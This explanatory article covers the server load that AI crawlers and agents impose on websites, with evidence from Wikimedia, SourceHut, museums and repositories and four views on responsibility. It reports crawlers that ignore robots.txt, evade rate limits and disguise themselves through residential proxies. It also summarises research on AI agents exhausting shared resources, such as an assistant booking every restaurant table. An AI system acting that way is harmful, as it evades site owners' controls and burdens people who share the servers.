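# Aggregate load from AI crawlers and agents on shared web infrastructure

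## How web pages are served and which AI systems fetch them

Aggregate load from AI crawlers and agents is the combined demand that automated programs place on the computers behind the web when they work for AI companies or for people who use AI products. Some of these programs gather text in bulk to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others fetch a page to answer a question someone has just asked a chatbot, or open a browser and fill in a form for a user. They all use the same machines as human visitors. By some counts, bots (automated programs of any kind) make up more than half of web traffic. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, cites the security firm Imperva, which put bots above 53% of all requests to its customers in 2025, and Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites and put bots at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Neither count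 separates AI programs from other bots.

### From the browser to the origin server and back

When a reader clicks a link, the browser sends a request containing the page's address, in the format of HTTP, the web's common protocol. On a small site, the request goes straight to the origin server, the machine that produces the site's pages, which sends the page back. Larger sites put other machines between the browser and the origin server to hold copies of pages that earlier visitors fetched. A set of these machines, spread over many cities so that most readers have one nearby, is called a content delivery network (CDN). Some site owners build their own CDN, but most rent space on one from a company such as Cloudflare or Fastly.

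The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, runs its own network of two primary data centres and five caching centres, which together handle about 25 billion page views a month, according to Petrillo and Müller in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. A reader's request goes first to a caching centre chosen by location. If that centre holds a copy of the article, it returns the copy immediately, which is called a cache hit. If it doesn't, the request is a cache miss and goes on to a primary data centre, where Wikipedia's software produces the page. The caching centre then sends the page to the reader and keeps a copy for later requests.

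Caches work well for people because people tend to read the same things. In May 2026, fewer than 9% of human requests needed a trip to the origin server, compared with more than 51% of automated AI requests, according to Fastly's *AI traffic grew 6.5x faster than human traffic this year* (2026). But when a big event happens, readers crowd onto one Wikipedia article while editors keep changing it, and each edit makes the cached copy obsolete. Petrillo and Müller give the example of the announcement of Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025.

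The work a server does on a cache miss depends on the page. A static page is a file on disk that the server only has to read and send. Software builds a computed page when a request arrives, by looking up the contents in a database and fitting them into a template. Search results are computed pages, as are comparisons between two old versions of a wiki article and views of a file in a software project as it stood on a past date. A cache can store computed pages too, but a wiki that keeps every past version of every article has so many possible pages that most will never be requested twice.

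Some invented numbers help here. Suppose a small wiki's server can compute eight pages at a time and needs 0.4 seconds for each. Its ceiling is 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 computed pages a second. If a cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, only one request in ten reaches the server, and the site as a whole can handle 200 requests a second. In general

*requests the site can handle = pages the origin server can compute ÷ (1 − hit rate)*

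so a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% halves the site's capacity, to 100 requests a second, with no change to the hardware. Above the ceiling, requests wait in a queue. The queue lengthens for as long as the excess lasts, pages load more and more slowly, and in the end browsers give up and show an error.

### What a site pays for and who shares it

Every page a site serves uses bandwidth, whether it comes from a cache or from the origin server, and hosting companies commonly charge for the volume of data or cap it. Processor time is used mainly when a page has to be computed because it isn't in the cache. An owner who runs short of processor time must rent or buy more servers, or let the site slow down. Staff also have to notice that the site is slow, work out which requests are responsible and change the settings, often at short notice. Petrillo and Müller count the workload of Wikimedia's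 infrastructure teams, as well as the traffic itself, among the burdens that bots create.

The organisations that bear these costs are funded in different ways. A shop can recover them from sales. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for its servers largely with donations, and volunteers write and maintain the articles. As Petrillo and Müller write of Wikimedia, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". University libraries and public archives run their catalogues on public or institutional budgets, which rarely increase mid-year to cover extra traffic. Many open-source software projects depend on a few volunteers who maintain the server in their spare time.

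All visitors also share the server's capacity. If a server can compute 20 pages a second, requests from bots, students and editors all count toward that limit. Different services may run on the same machines, so heavy reading of one can slow another. Many sites also use shared commercial networks in front of their servers. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network.

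Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that an action imposes on people who had no part in deciding on it. When a driver joins a crowded motorway at rush hour, for example, she uses her own fuel and time, but other drivers bear the delay that her car adds to their journeys.

### The signals a site can send

The people who run a website have several ways to tell automated programs what they would like them to do. The oldest is robots.txt, a small text file at the top level of a site that lists which pages automated programs may fetch. It began as a proposal in 1994, and in 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a formal specification, RFC 9309. A file might read:

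```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /search/
Crawl-delay: 1
```

The first rule disallows the whole site for GPTBot, a crawler run by the AI company OpenAI. The second disallows the search pages for ClaudeBot, a crawler run by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and sets a one-second delay between requests. Crawl-delay is not part of the standard, but Anthropic says it supports the instruction. The standard only lets a site allow or disallow access by program name and path. As Chowdhury points out, it cannot specify a rate or a price, and nothing on the server enforces robots.txt, so obeying it is voluntary.

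Such rules work only if the program identifies itself, which it does in the User-Agent, a line of text sent with each request. A browser's User-Agent gives the browser's make and version, and the one sent by ChatGPT's on-demand fetcher includes "ChatGPT-User/1.0". The sender can write anything in this line, including the name of someone else's crawler. OpenAI therefore publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, so that a site's staff can check whether a visitor named GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. This check doesn't detect a program that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

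The server also sends signals in its reply, which begins with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means that the page follows, 404 that no such page exists, and 403 that the server refuses to provide it. Two other codes deal with load. Code 429 means "too many requests", and servers usually send it when a client (any program that sends requests) exceeds its rate limit, a cap on how many requests it may make in a given time. Code 503 means that the service is temporarily unavailable, perhaps because it is overloaded. With either code, the server can include a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait before trying again, or a date and time to wait until. But Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) note in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study of how AI services fetch web pages, that the specifications do not require clients to wait.

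The Cache-Control header sets how long a browser or cache may reuse its copy of a page before checking for changes. A value of "max-age=3600", for example, allows an hour. To check, a client can send the date or version label of its copy. If nothing has changed, the server replies with code 304 and leaves out the page, which saves bandwidth and sometimes computation. A client that discards its copies, or never sends the date or label, downloads the full page each time. Cache-Control cannot make a client keep a copy or stop a company from keeping one for too long.

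All of these signals are advisory, and Chen and colleagues found that AI companies follow them selectively. A site can also enforce a rate limit by refusing requests above it. Refusing a request uses far fewer resources than generating a page, but a machine still has to receive each request, classify it and send the refusal, and the client can retry immediately.

### Four kinds of AI traffic

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts the AI programs that visit websites into four kinds by what they do there. OpenAI runs at least one of each. The shares below are for November 2026 and come from *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), which compiled them from Cloudflare's public traffic statistics, Cloudflare Radar. Elbeyoglu heads a company that sells search-marketing tools.

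| Kind | What starts a fetch | OpenAI's program | Program's share | Share of the whole kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | The operator's schedule | GPTBot | 6.8% of AI-bot requests | 41.5% of AI-bot requests |
| Search-index crawler | The operator's schedule | OAI-SearchBot | 5.3% of AI-bot requests | 11.6% of AI-bot requests |
| AI search agent | A user's question | ChatGPT-User | 1.0% of AI-bot requests | 3.6% of AI-bot requests (Radar's "user action" class) |
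| Browsing agent | A user's task | ChatGPT agent | About 6.9% of all bot requests | No figure on the same basis |

A training crawler collects pages in bulk to train AI models. It follows links across whole sites on a schedule set by its operator (the company or person that runs it), and no user is waiting for any one page. Fastly reports that crawler activity on its network stays fairly even around the clock, while human traffic rises and falls with the working day. The share of AI-bot requests made for training peaked at 52.6% in June 2026 and has declined since.

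A search-index crawler works in much the same way, but it builds an index from which a chatbot or search engine later picks sources for its answers. Search-index crawlers made 2.6% of AI-bot requests in January 2026 and more than four times that share in November. The distinction matters to site owners, who may be happy to appear in answers but unwilling to supply training text. In a Radar scan of 4,468 robots.txt files on November 30, 959 had at least one rule against GPTBot and 335 had one against OAI-SearchBot.

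Crawling for training and crawling for search are not always separate. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both of its crawlers, which spares the site a second visit. Other companies use one crawler for everything. Radar classes 42.3% of AI-bot requests as mixed-purpose, which equals the combined shares of Google's Googlebot (26.3%), Apple's Applebot (8.3%) and Microsoft's Bingbot (7.7%). Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, place all three among the crawlers that combine search with training. A large part of what Radar counts as AI traffic therefore also puts sites into ordinary search results, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it serves each use.

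An AI search agent fetches pages on demand to answer one user's question. When someone asks ChatGPT about a museum's opening hours, for example, ChatGPT-User requests the museum's page within seconds. Chen and colleagues break the process into three stages. The agent fetches the page as a browser would, converts it into text a language model can read, and may then keep that text to answer other people's questions. One question can also set off several fetches. In their tests, none of the services picked up text that appears only after a browser runs JavaScript, the programming language of interactive pages. This traffic depends on how many people use chatbots and when they use them. Fastly, which divides AI requests only into crawlers and on-demand "fetchers", attributed 15% of them to fetchers in May 2026. That is well above Radar's figure for user actions, but the two companies serve different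 sites and define their categories differently.

A browsing agent operates a real browser to carry out tasks that take many steps, such as finding a flight and filling in the booking form. At each step, a language model receives the current page as code, a screenshot or both, and chooses the next action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The software performs the action, and the cycle repeats with the updated page. In trials by Wang and colleagues, most agents finished booking, shopping and forum tasks within about three minutes. Some of these browsers run in the operator's data centre, and a few of those have their own names, such as Google's Google-Agent. Others run on the user's computer.

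It is hard to say how much traffic browsing agents produce. The 6.9% for ChatGPT agent is a share of all bot traffic, while the other rows give shares of AI-bot requests, a smaller total. Radar's monthly data also omitted this agent from May to September 2026, so its sudden appearance in October may reflect a change in counting more than a change in use. Other measurements are far lower. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from agent-driven browsers in September, in a quarter with nearly 25 billion AI requests. If a third of the quarter's AI requests came in September, these browsers made about 0.7% of that month's total. Their September count was more than four times August's.

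Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted visitors instead of requests. He found that browsing agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days in November, on sites belonging to a few dozen customers of his detection service. The two counts differ because a browser downloads scripts, images and data files along with each page, so a single visit can produce dozens of requests. None of these companies sees every agent. An agent that runs on a user's own computer typically sends an ordinary browser's User-Agent from a home connection, and Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one of the seven browsing agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

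## Four views of who should answer for the load

Site owners can rarely prove which company sent the requests that slowed their servers, and observers disagree about who should fix the problem. Many owners of small sites blame the AI companies. Some researchers see a collective harm with no single culprit. Digital-rights groups want automated reading to remain free and advise sites on how to cope with it. Cloudflare and others want AI companies to pay for what they fetch.

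### Companies are shifting their costs onto others

Drew DeVault founded SourceHut, a service where programmers store and share code. In a personal opinion post, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025), he complained that dealing with AI crawlers had taken between 20% and 100% of his working time each week for months. He said SourceHut was going down briefly dozens of times a week, important projects had been delayed, and his countermeasures sometimes affected real users. The title uses "externalizing" in the economists' sense, since AI companies get the text and SourceHut pays to serve it.

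DeVault had faced the same problem before. Four years earlier, cryptocurrency miners had swamped SourceHut's build service, which automatically compiles and tests users' code, and he began charging for it. Google's mirror for the Go programming language, which keeps copies of published code packages, then downloaded terabytes from SourceHut. DeVault thought Google found this cheaper than keeping track of what it already had, although some code hosts run for a year on less than one Google engineer earns.

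In *Creepy crawlies* (2026), Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the Linux kernel project's servers at the Linux Foundation, adds that AI companies could get the same text while putting very little load on the site. He explains that the project keeps its code in Git, a system that records every change, or "commit", to a set of files. Anyone can download the whole history with one command, `git clone`. Scrapers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) instead request a separate web page for each commit, and the server has to generate every one. The main Linux repository has about 1.48 million commits, and the site also hosts 922 variants of it, called forks, which contain mostly the same commits. Every commit has its own address in every fork, which makes about 1.4 billion commit pages (1.48 million × 922), nearly all of them duplicates. Treating every site alike saves a crawler's operator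 from writing special code for Git, but it uses more of the site's processor time.

Both men also describe deliberate disguise. Ryabitsev writes that the bots identified themselves at first, so he blocked them by name. They then posed as ordinary browsers, and he blocked their network addresses. Now they arrive from millions of home and mobile connections, each used for four or five requests and then not again. They do this through residential proxies, services that route a customer's requests through other people's devices, and Ryabitsev suspects that smart TV apps supply many of the connections. Changing the bots' appearance after each block is much harder to explain by carelessness than failing to look for a bulk download.

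The developer Xe Iaso reached the same conclusion after Amazon's crawler repeatedly knocked out Iaso's code server, as Ars Technica's *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic* (2025) reports. Iaso wrote Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's device complete a small computation, called a proof-of-work challenge, before the server sends the page. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso accepts that well-behaved bots leave when asked but says that most AI scrapers are not well-behaved. "In a just world, this software would not need to exist," Iaso writes. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reports that Anubis's users include GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, and the UN agency UNESCO.

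Ryabitsev concedes that, although scrapers occupy a good part of his servers' capacity, the site more often goes down because a badly designed build system downloads the code to 20 machines at once. The system's owners may have nothing to do with AI and probably don't know they caused the outage.

### The harm is collective and mostly unintended

One branch of AI safety research studies this kind of unintended damage, which can arise when many AI systems act together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that most safety work examines one system at a time and asks whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. They argue that the combined result can be disastrous even if every system passes this test. Minor harmful behaviour may be "tolerable in isolation" but add up in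 ways that nobody would notice by inspecting a single agent. They list web services among the common resources that companies' agents might exhaust.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant has done its job well, and one such customer does little harm, but restaurants could not take bookings in the usual way if everyone used such an assistant. Hammond and colleagues think many social arrangements work only because people are limited in number and in what they can do. A free website is arguably one of these. Its owner can serve anyone who asks because a human reader opens only so many pages in an hour.

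They also cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake or a pasture, or must limit pollution in a shared industrial region. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. These agents were told that the resource was shared and how much of it remained. An AI search agent that fetches a page usually has no comparable information about the server's condition.

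On this view it is hard to hold anyone responsible after the fact. Legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, a court might hold neither liable. If many agents contributed, the court would also have to divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one responsible party, could help with this. They expect companies to do too little on their own, and they put more weight on prevention through shared protocols, identifiers for agents, and public support for tools that companies have little reason to build.

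Hammond and colleagues were writing about the future in February 2025, when they considered groups of advanced agents still rare, and they did not measure web traffic. More direct support comes from Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation, who told the IETF in July 2025 that big companies do not always have an overview of their own traffic and that several teams in one company may take the same data. They added that new companies don't understand the damage they cause or what it costs to maintain the sites they treat as "free data".

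The same presentation describes crawlers that ignore robots.txt, get around rate limits and give false identities, so Wikimedia's experience also supports DeVault's complaint. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse after more than a year of public complaints from site owners, because a company that sends out a new crawler can reasonably be expected to know what it might do to a small server.

### Automated reading must stay free, and sites should adapt

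Tori Noble, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to remedies that let a site decide who may use automated programs to read its public pages. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026), she writes that archivists use these programs to preserve old pages, reporters to investigate discrimination and shoppers to compare prices. She accepts that AI bots strain websites and sometimes take them offline, and that some sites cannot afford better equipment.

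One such remedy is Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which a bot proves its identity with a cryptographic signature. Noble welcomes the effort to protect sites from overly aggressive bots. But once sites can check identities, they can admit only bots on an approved list and shut out competitors, critics or anyone who hasn't paid. In July 2026 EFF gave examples of work that depends on anonymity. When the news site The Markup investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results, its crawlers posed as ordinary Firefox browsers so that Amazon would show them what shoppers see. Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who were using automated tools to study misinformation there. The Internet Archive (2026), which keeps copies of old web pages, warns that rules against abusive AI scraping could also stop useful bots.

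EFF wants the remedy to target excessive crawling, whoever is behind it. In 2025, EFF's *Keeping the Web Up Under the Weight of AI Crawlers* asked bot operators to follow robots.txt, label their programs with a name, a purpose and a contact, and give site owners a way to request a slower pace. It advised site owners, in the meantime, to put a cache in front of the server, replace computed pages with static ones where they can, and rate-limit the heaviest clients. EFF also suggested that specialised providers could supply the data to all AI companies, so that each company does not have to scrape every site.

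This advice is sensible, but it suits some sites better than others. A newspaper can store today's articles as static pages, whereas Ryabitsev's server has over a billion commit pages that hardly anyone requests twice. EFF admits that its measures are technically demanding and incomplete, and that rate limits work poorly against a scraper spread over many addresses. Its request that bots identify themselves is also in some tension with its defence of The Markup's disguised crawlers. The two are consistent only if self-identification is a courtesy that a bot's operator may sometimes have good reason to omit. Site owners cannot tell from their logs whether a disguised crawler belongs to a reporter who has such a reason or a company that doesn't.

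In Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick, who has long written in favour of an open internet, says it is reasonable for a site to refuse crawlers that collect training data. He sees a fetch for one person's question as different, because the program is doing what that person could do with a browser. He gives his own AI editing tool a list of his sources, for example, so that it can check his facts. After Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of fetching pages from test sites whose robots.txt forbade all bots, Masnick replied that Cloudflare wanted robots.txt to govern the questions of individual users, which would break "how the web works". He also warns that the same reasoning could let sites block the tools that read pages aloud to blind users.

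Masnick distinguishes requests by their purpose, but a cache miss puts the same load on the server whatever the purpose. His proposals are also vague. *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* objects that he calls for new business models and better attribution without explaining what they would be.

### The old exchange has broken, so access should be paid for

For most of the web's history, site owners let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent back visitors who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Chowdhury calls this an "unwritten bargain." AI services often answer users' questions themselves, so those users never visit the sites. According to Tech Policy Press' *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House*, AI crawlers also harm sites by slowing them down for the human visitors who remain.

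Chowdhury's main evidence is a ratio that Cloudflare publishes, the pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site. In mid-2026 Google's ratio was about 5, Perplexity's was about 190 and OpenAI's was in the high hundreds. Anthropic's had fallen below 2,000, from 38,000 a year earlier. Visits from phone apps often carry no record of where the visitor came from, so the true ratios may be lower, but almost certainly not by enough for the AI companies' ratios to match Google's.

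Google's low ratio also doesn't reflect a change in its search results. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when a Google search produced an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. If they did, a site can lose readers even to the search engine that used to send them. Losing readers matters to sites without advertising too. Petrillo and Müller say that Wikipedia, for example, relies on its visitors to become contributors and donors.

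Cloudflare's answer is to block AI crawlers unless a site's owner lets them in, and to let the owner set a price. In 2025 it began blocking them by default on new sites and testing a system called "pay per crawl", as Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* describes. Chowdhury agrees that sites should be able to charge, but he is uneasy that one private company sets the default terms for so much of the web. He also notes that Cloudflare both publishes the ratio and sells the remedy. His proposal, terms.txt, would let any site post its terms and enforce them on its own server.

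Payment would reduce the load only if the bill grew with the number of pages fetched. Cloudflare is experimenting with paying publishers when their text appears in an answer, because it considers the number of fetches a poor measure of value. Under that arrangement, a company that fetched a million pages and used ten of them in its answers would pay only for those ten.

Critics doubt that most sites would earn much from charging crawlers. Masnick expects that even his site's more than 80,000 articles are worth very little among the billions of items used to train a model. *Cloudflare Creates AI Crawler Tollbooth* (2025) warns instead that charges could hinder academic researchers and open-source projects with little money.

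Payment also raises a question of control for Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. In *Mining the commons*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) write that these deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which landowners once fenced off common land for private gain. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia on the understanding that nobody would own it. If its budget comes to depend on a few AI companies, those companies can influence its decisions by threatening to end their deals.

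Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on high-volume AI use of Wikipedia. They say that charging becomes enclosure when the terms are secret, cover only a few companies and are not overseen by the community. They would cap the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company may provide, and spend some of the levy on Wikipedia editions in languages with few resources.

### The facts on which the views depend

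This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much an open web is worth, but each view also assumes certain facts, including how much load there is and who causes it. DeVault and Iaso call the bots AI scrapers mainly because of how they behave. Grant Slater, a developer at the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, was more careful in speaking to the news site openDemocracy, whose report also appears in Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026). "We assume they are scraping data to fuel AI LLMs," he said, or working for start-ups that supply AI companies. If intermediaries send most of the disguised traffic, the large AI companies may share the blame as customers, but improving how their own crawlers behave would do little to reduce that traffic.

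People also disagree about whether it would be enough for all crawlers to follow the existing rules. Iaso's account suggests that it would, since the polite bots stop when asked and the others cause the trouble. Hammond and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Thirty crawlers that each kept to one request a second would still overload a server that can compute only 20 pages a second, without any of them breaking a rule. The answer determines whether sites need better enforcement of existing rules or new rules that limit the total load.

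EFF's position depends heavily on the side effects of blocking. If a site could block only abusive bots, its owner would have much less need for laws or payment systems. Iaso admits that Anubis locks out people who use text-only browsers or turn off JavaScript, and that it keeps a site out of search engines. MIT Media Lab's *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* predicts that sites will respond to AI crawlers with more logins, paywalls and tolls, which will harm journalists and researchers who also rely on crawling. Site owners tend to reply that nobody can use a site when its server has crashed.

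It is also unclear what could bind the operators of crawlers. In June 2026 New York's legislature approved a bill against bots that hide their identity from news sites (GovTech, *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites*, 2026), and in early August it was awaiting the governor's decision. A similar federal bill followed in late July. It was written by a trade association of news publishers and would make AI crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. EFF and 18 other groups asked the governor to veto the New York bill, arguing that unmasking crawlers "won't fix these server strains". They seem to be right on that narrow point, because a crawler can give its name and still send too many requests. The New York bill also covers only news sites, so it would not help a code host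 or a wiki. Payment might not bind every operator either. Chowdhury concedes that his system cannot force a program to identify itself, so a scraper hidden behind home connections could keep reading a site's public pages without paying.

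## How much load sites report and how surely it comes from AI

Most public evidence about the load comes from the people who run the affected sites. Since late 2024, librarians, museum staff and volunteer programmers have described surges of automated requests. They usually do so after an outage, and most blame companies that collect text to train AI models. They have good evidence that programs sent the requests, but much weaker evidence about who ran the programs and why.

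### Surveys of repositories and museums

The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) represents online archives where universities publish research papers for anyone to read. In April 2025 it surveyed its members about bots. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) draws on 66 replies: 22 from the United States and Canada, 22 from Europe, 21 from other regions and one of unknown origin. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory at the University of Victoria, more than 90% of these repositories had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and their services slowed down or stopped.

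The survey shows that at least 60 repositories had this problem by the spring of 2025. The 90% figure can't be extended to all repositories, because COAR (2025) introduced the survey by telling members that more and more AI bots were crawling repositories and sometimes causing outages. A manager whose server had just crashed had much more reason to reply than one whose server was quiet.

The survey invitation also attributed the problem to AI before anyone had answered. Some later accounts are more careful. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* describes the crawlers as "often assumed to be AI bots". UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) has AI in its title but describes the survey as a study of a sudden increase in "bots" generally.

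In the same month, the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University's law school, sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for galleries, libraries, archives and museums. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports on the 43 institutions that replied and on 17 follow-up interviews. The institutions were in Europe, North America and Oceania, and ranged from national libraries to small community groups. Thirty-nine had noticed more traffic. Of those, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not think so, and two were unsure how to measure it.

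Weinberg writes in his summary that the 27 blamed bots that collect AI training data. His questionnaire had "AI-Related Bot Activity" in its title, but the question asked only whether respondents attributed the increase "to bot traffic", so some of the 27 may have meant bots of any kind. He also writes that the results almost certainly reflect a strong response bias, and that attributing traffic is "more art than science".

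Some of the interviewed institutions relied on Cloudflare's classification of their visitors, though others distrusted figures from a company that also sells protection against bots. Many judged visitors by their behaviour. A person who opens a page in an online collection typically looks at the object for six to eight seconds, then follows one link or leaves. The suspected bots downloaded every version of every image and followed all the links at once. Weinberg also cites the library of the University of North Carolina, whose catalogue received about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024. On December 4 alone it received 11,329, from thousands of different addresses. Local interest could not plausibly explain the increase, so the library could be confident that a program was responsible, but it could not tell from the searches whose program it was.

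Weinberg's respondents also supplied charts showing how surges affect small sites. One collection gets about 500 visits on a normal day and about 10,000 on one day each month. Another site's processor load jumped from under 25% to 100% shortly before 12:20. Staff restarted the server, but the load returned to 100% as soon as it came back up at about 12:37. The bots had gone by 12:55. A third institution estimated that it had one such incident a day, lasting about three minutes. A company that hosts collections for other institutions had already raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic.

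Few of the institutions had counted bots before the first crisis, and several realised afterwards that bots accounted for some of what had looked like growing readership. One recorded a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 remained after it filtered out suspected bots. If the filter was accurate, bots made seven of every eight visits.

### Figures from individual sites

The Wikimedia Foundation can measure its traffic far better than a small museum can. In April 2025, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models. By July, Petrillo and Müller were describing it as a 50% increase in bandwidth generally, "largely caused by bots".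 The April version is the better one to quote because media files are large, so the bandwidth they use can grow quickly while other traffic does not. Neither publication breaks the growth down by company or purpose.

Mueller and her colleagues illustrate the effect of the extra traffic with what happened when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers managed. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. People caused the surge, but the foundation argues that bots had already used up part of the spare capacity. For example, if a connection can carry three times its January 2024 traffic and ordinary traffic then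 grows by half, a surge that doubles traffic is enough to fill it.

A Wikipedia editor who writes as HaeB offered a partly different explanation when The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, republished the post. Anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, but Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade. HaeB thought the foundation had contributed to its own problem, because people who wanted all the images had no approved way to get them. Müller (the "Mueller" of the April post) accepted that bulk copies might help researchers and developers, but replied that bots were also scraping material Wikimedia did offer in bulk, probably because companies prefer tools that work on any site.

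A small database at the Pratt Institute in New York is at the other end of the scale. It runs on Wikibase, the software behind Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) reports that by the end of September 2025 the database was receiving about a million requests a day, or nearly 12 a second, on a rented machine with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. If each page took 0.4 seconds to compute, as in the invented example earlier, two processors could produce only five pages a second. Requests timed out, and the server ran short of memory over several days until someone restarted it.

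Miller saved about two weeks of logs before he put the site behind Cloudflare. Bots that identified themselves made only 15% of the requests. The rest were labelled as coming from ordinary browsers and arrived at 700 to 900 a minute, on a specialist research site that could not have so many readers. More than half of all traffic came from Brazil, although the project is American. Miller tried blocking addresses by hand, first a dozen at a time and then thousands, but new ones immediately replaced them.

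Reports from 2026 give larger numbers, often with less detail about how they were counted. In September, EN World, a news site and forum for tabletop game players, slowed down badly. Its owner, Russ Morrissey, blamed AI bots, which he said came in waves of as many as 90,000. Girdwood (2026) quotes his statement in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, but Morrissey did not explain what he had counted. If he meant network addresses, a single scraper could account for all 90,000. There is no reason to doubt the slowdown, but the number is not comparable with Miller's.

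At the Linux kernel's code site, Ryabitsev counted about 6 million requests a day for pages showing individual commits. In another post, under the name monsieuricon, he attributed about 7 million requests a day to bots, but called the figure "a guesstimate, because these bots look and act just like real browsers". Grant Slater of OpenStreetMap gave no total, but told openDemocracy (in the report reprinted by Naked Capitalism) that the project was now "at constant war" with scraping, which had increased dramatically over two years.

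In the summer of 2026, Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, reported an attack from 1.3 million different addresses within a couple of hours, the most intense he had seen. An earlier attack, which he had also called the heaviest yet, came from tens of thousands. LWN's server held up reasonably well in the summer attack because its staff had spent time on defences.

### What the 97% figure counted

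In March 2025 Ars Technica reported that some open-source projects were getting as much as 97% of their traffic from AI companies' bots, and other outlets, including Fudzilla, repeated the claim. Ars Technica took the figure from a LibreNews article by Niccolò Venerandi, who got it from numbers that Bart Piotrowski, a system administrator at the Linux desktop project GNOME, had posted about the project's code server. In about two and a half hours, the server received just over 80,000 requests, and about 3% of them passed Anubis's proof-of-work challenge.

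The 97% is therefore the share of requests to one server, during part of one day, that did not pass a test. Only later accounts attributed those requests to "AI companies" and applied the figure to several projects.

Failing the test is also an imperfect sign of a bot. One GNOME user wrote in the forum thread *Difficulty accessing Gitlab through proof-of-work/Anubis* that one browser had been stuck on the computation for about 30 minutes, while another on the same connection finished in seconds. Other people give up and close the page. Harmless programs, such as link checkers, fail too. Bots that pass the test may be a larger source of error. About a third of commit requests at the kernel's code site now pass the challenge, but Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate, even under what he calls generous assumptions.

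So the great majority of GNOME's requests in those hours were quite likely automated, and the true share could have been above 97%. But the test cannot distinguish AI companies' programs from anyone else's. GNOME judged that Anubis had worked well, and later told its users it had decided to move its filtering to a commercial service.

Averages over many sites are far lower than GNOME's figures. Newswav's *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* covers a security report on more than 130,000 web applications and data interfaces. The network company Akamai found in 2025 that AI bot activity had risen by 300% in a year but still made up nearly 1% of all bot traffic on its platform. These figures are compatible with GNOME's because most of a commercial network's customers are not code hosts with millions of rarely read pages, and a company can count only the AI bots it recognises.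 It may count a scraper that successfully imitates a browser under another category or as a human visitor.

### Why the senders are hard to identify

The simplest way to estimate AI's share of traffic is to count requests by the names bots give. Dennis Schubert did this for the servers of Diaspora, an open-source social network. A quarter of the traffic carried OpenAI's name, 15% Amazon's and 4.3% Anthropic's. In total, about 70% of requests came from AI companies. LibreNews and the Linux commentator nixCraft spread his figures widely.

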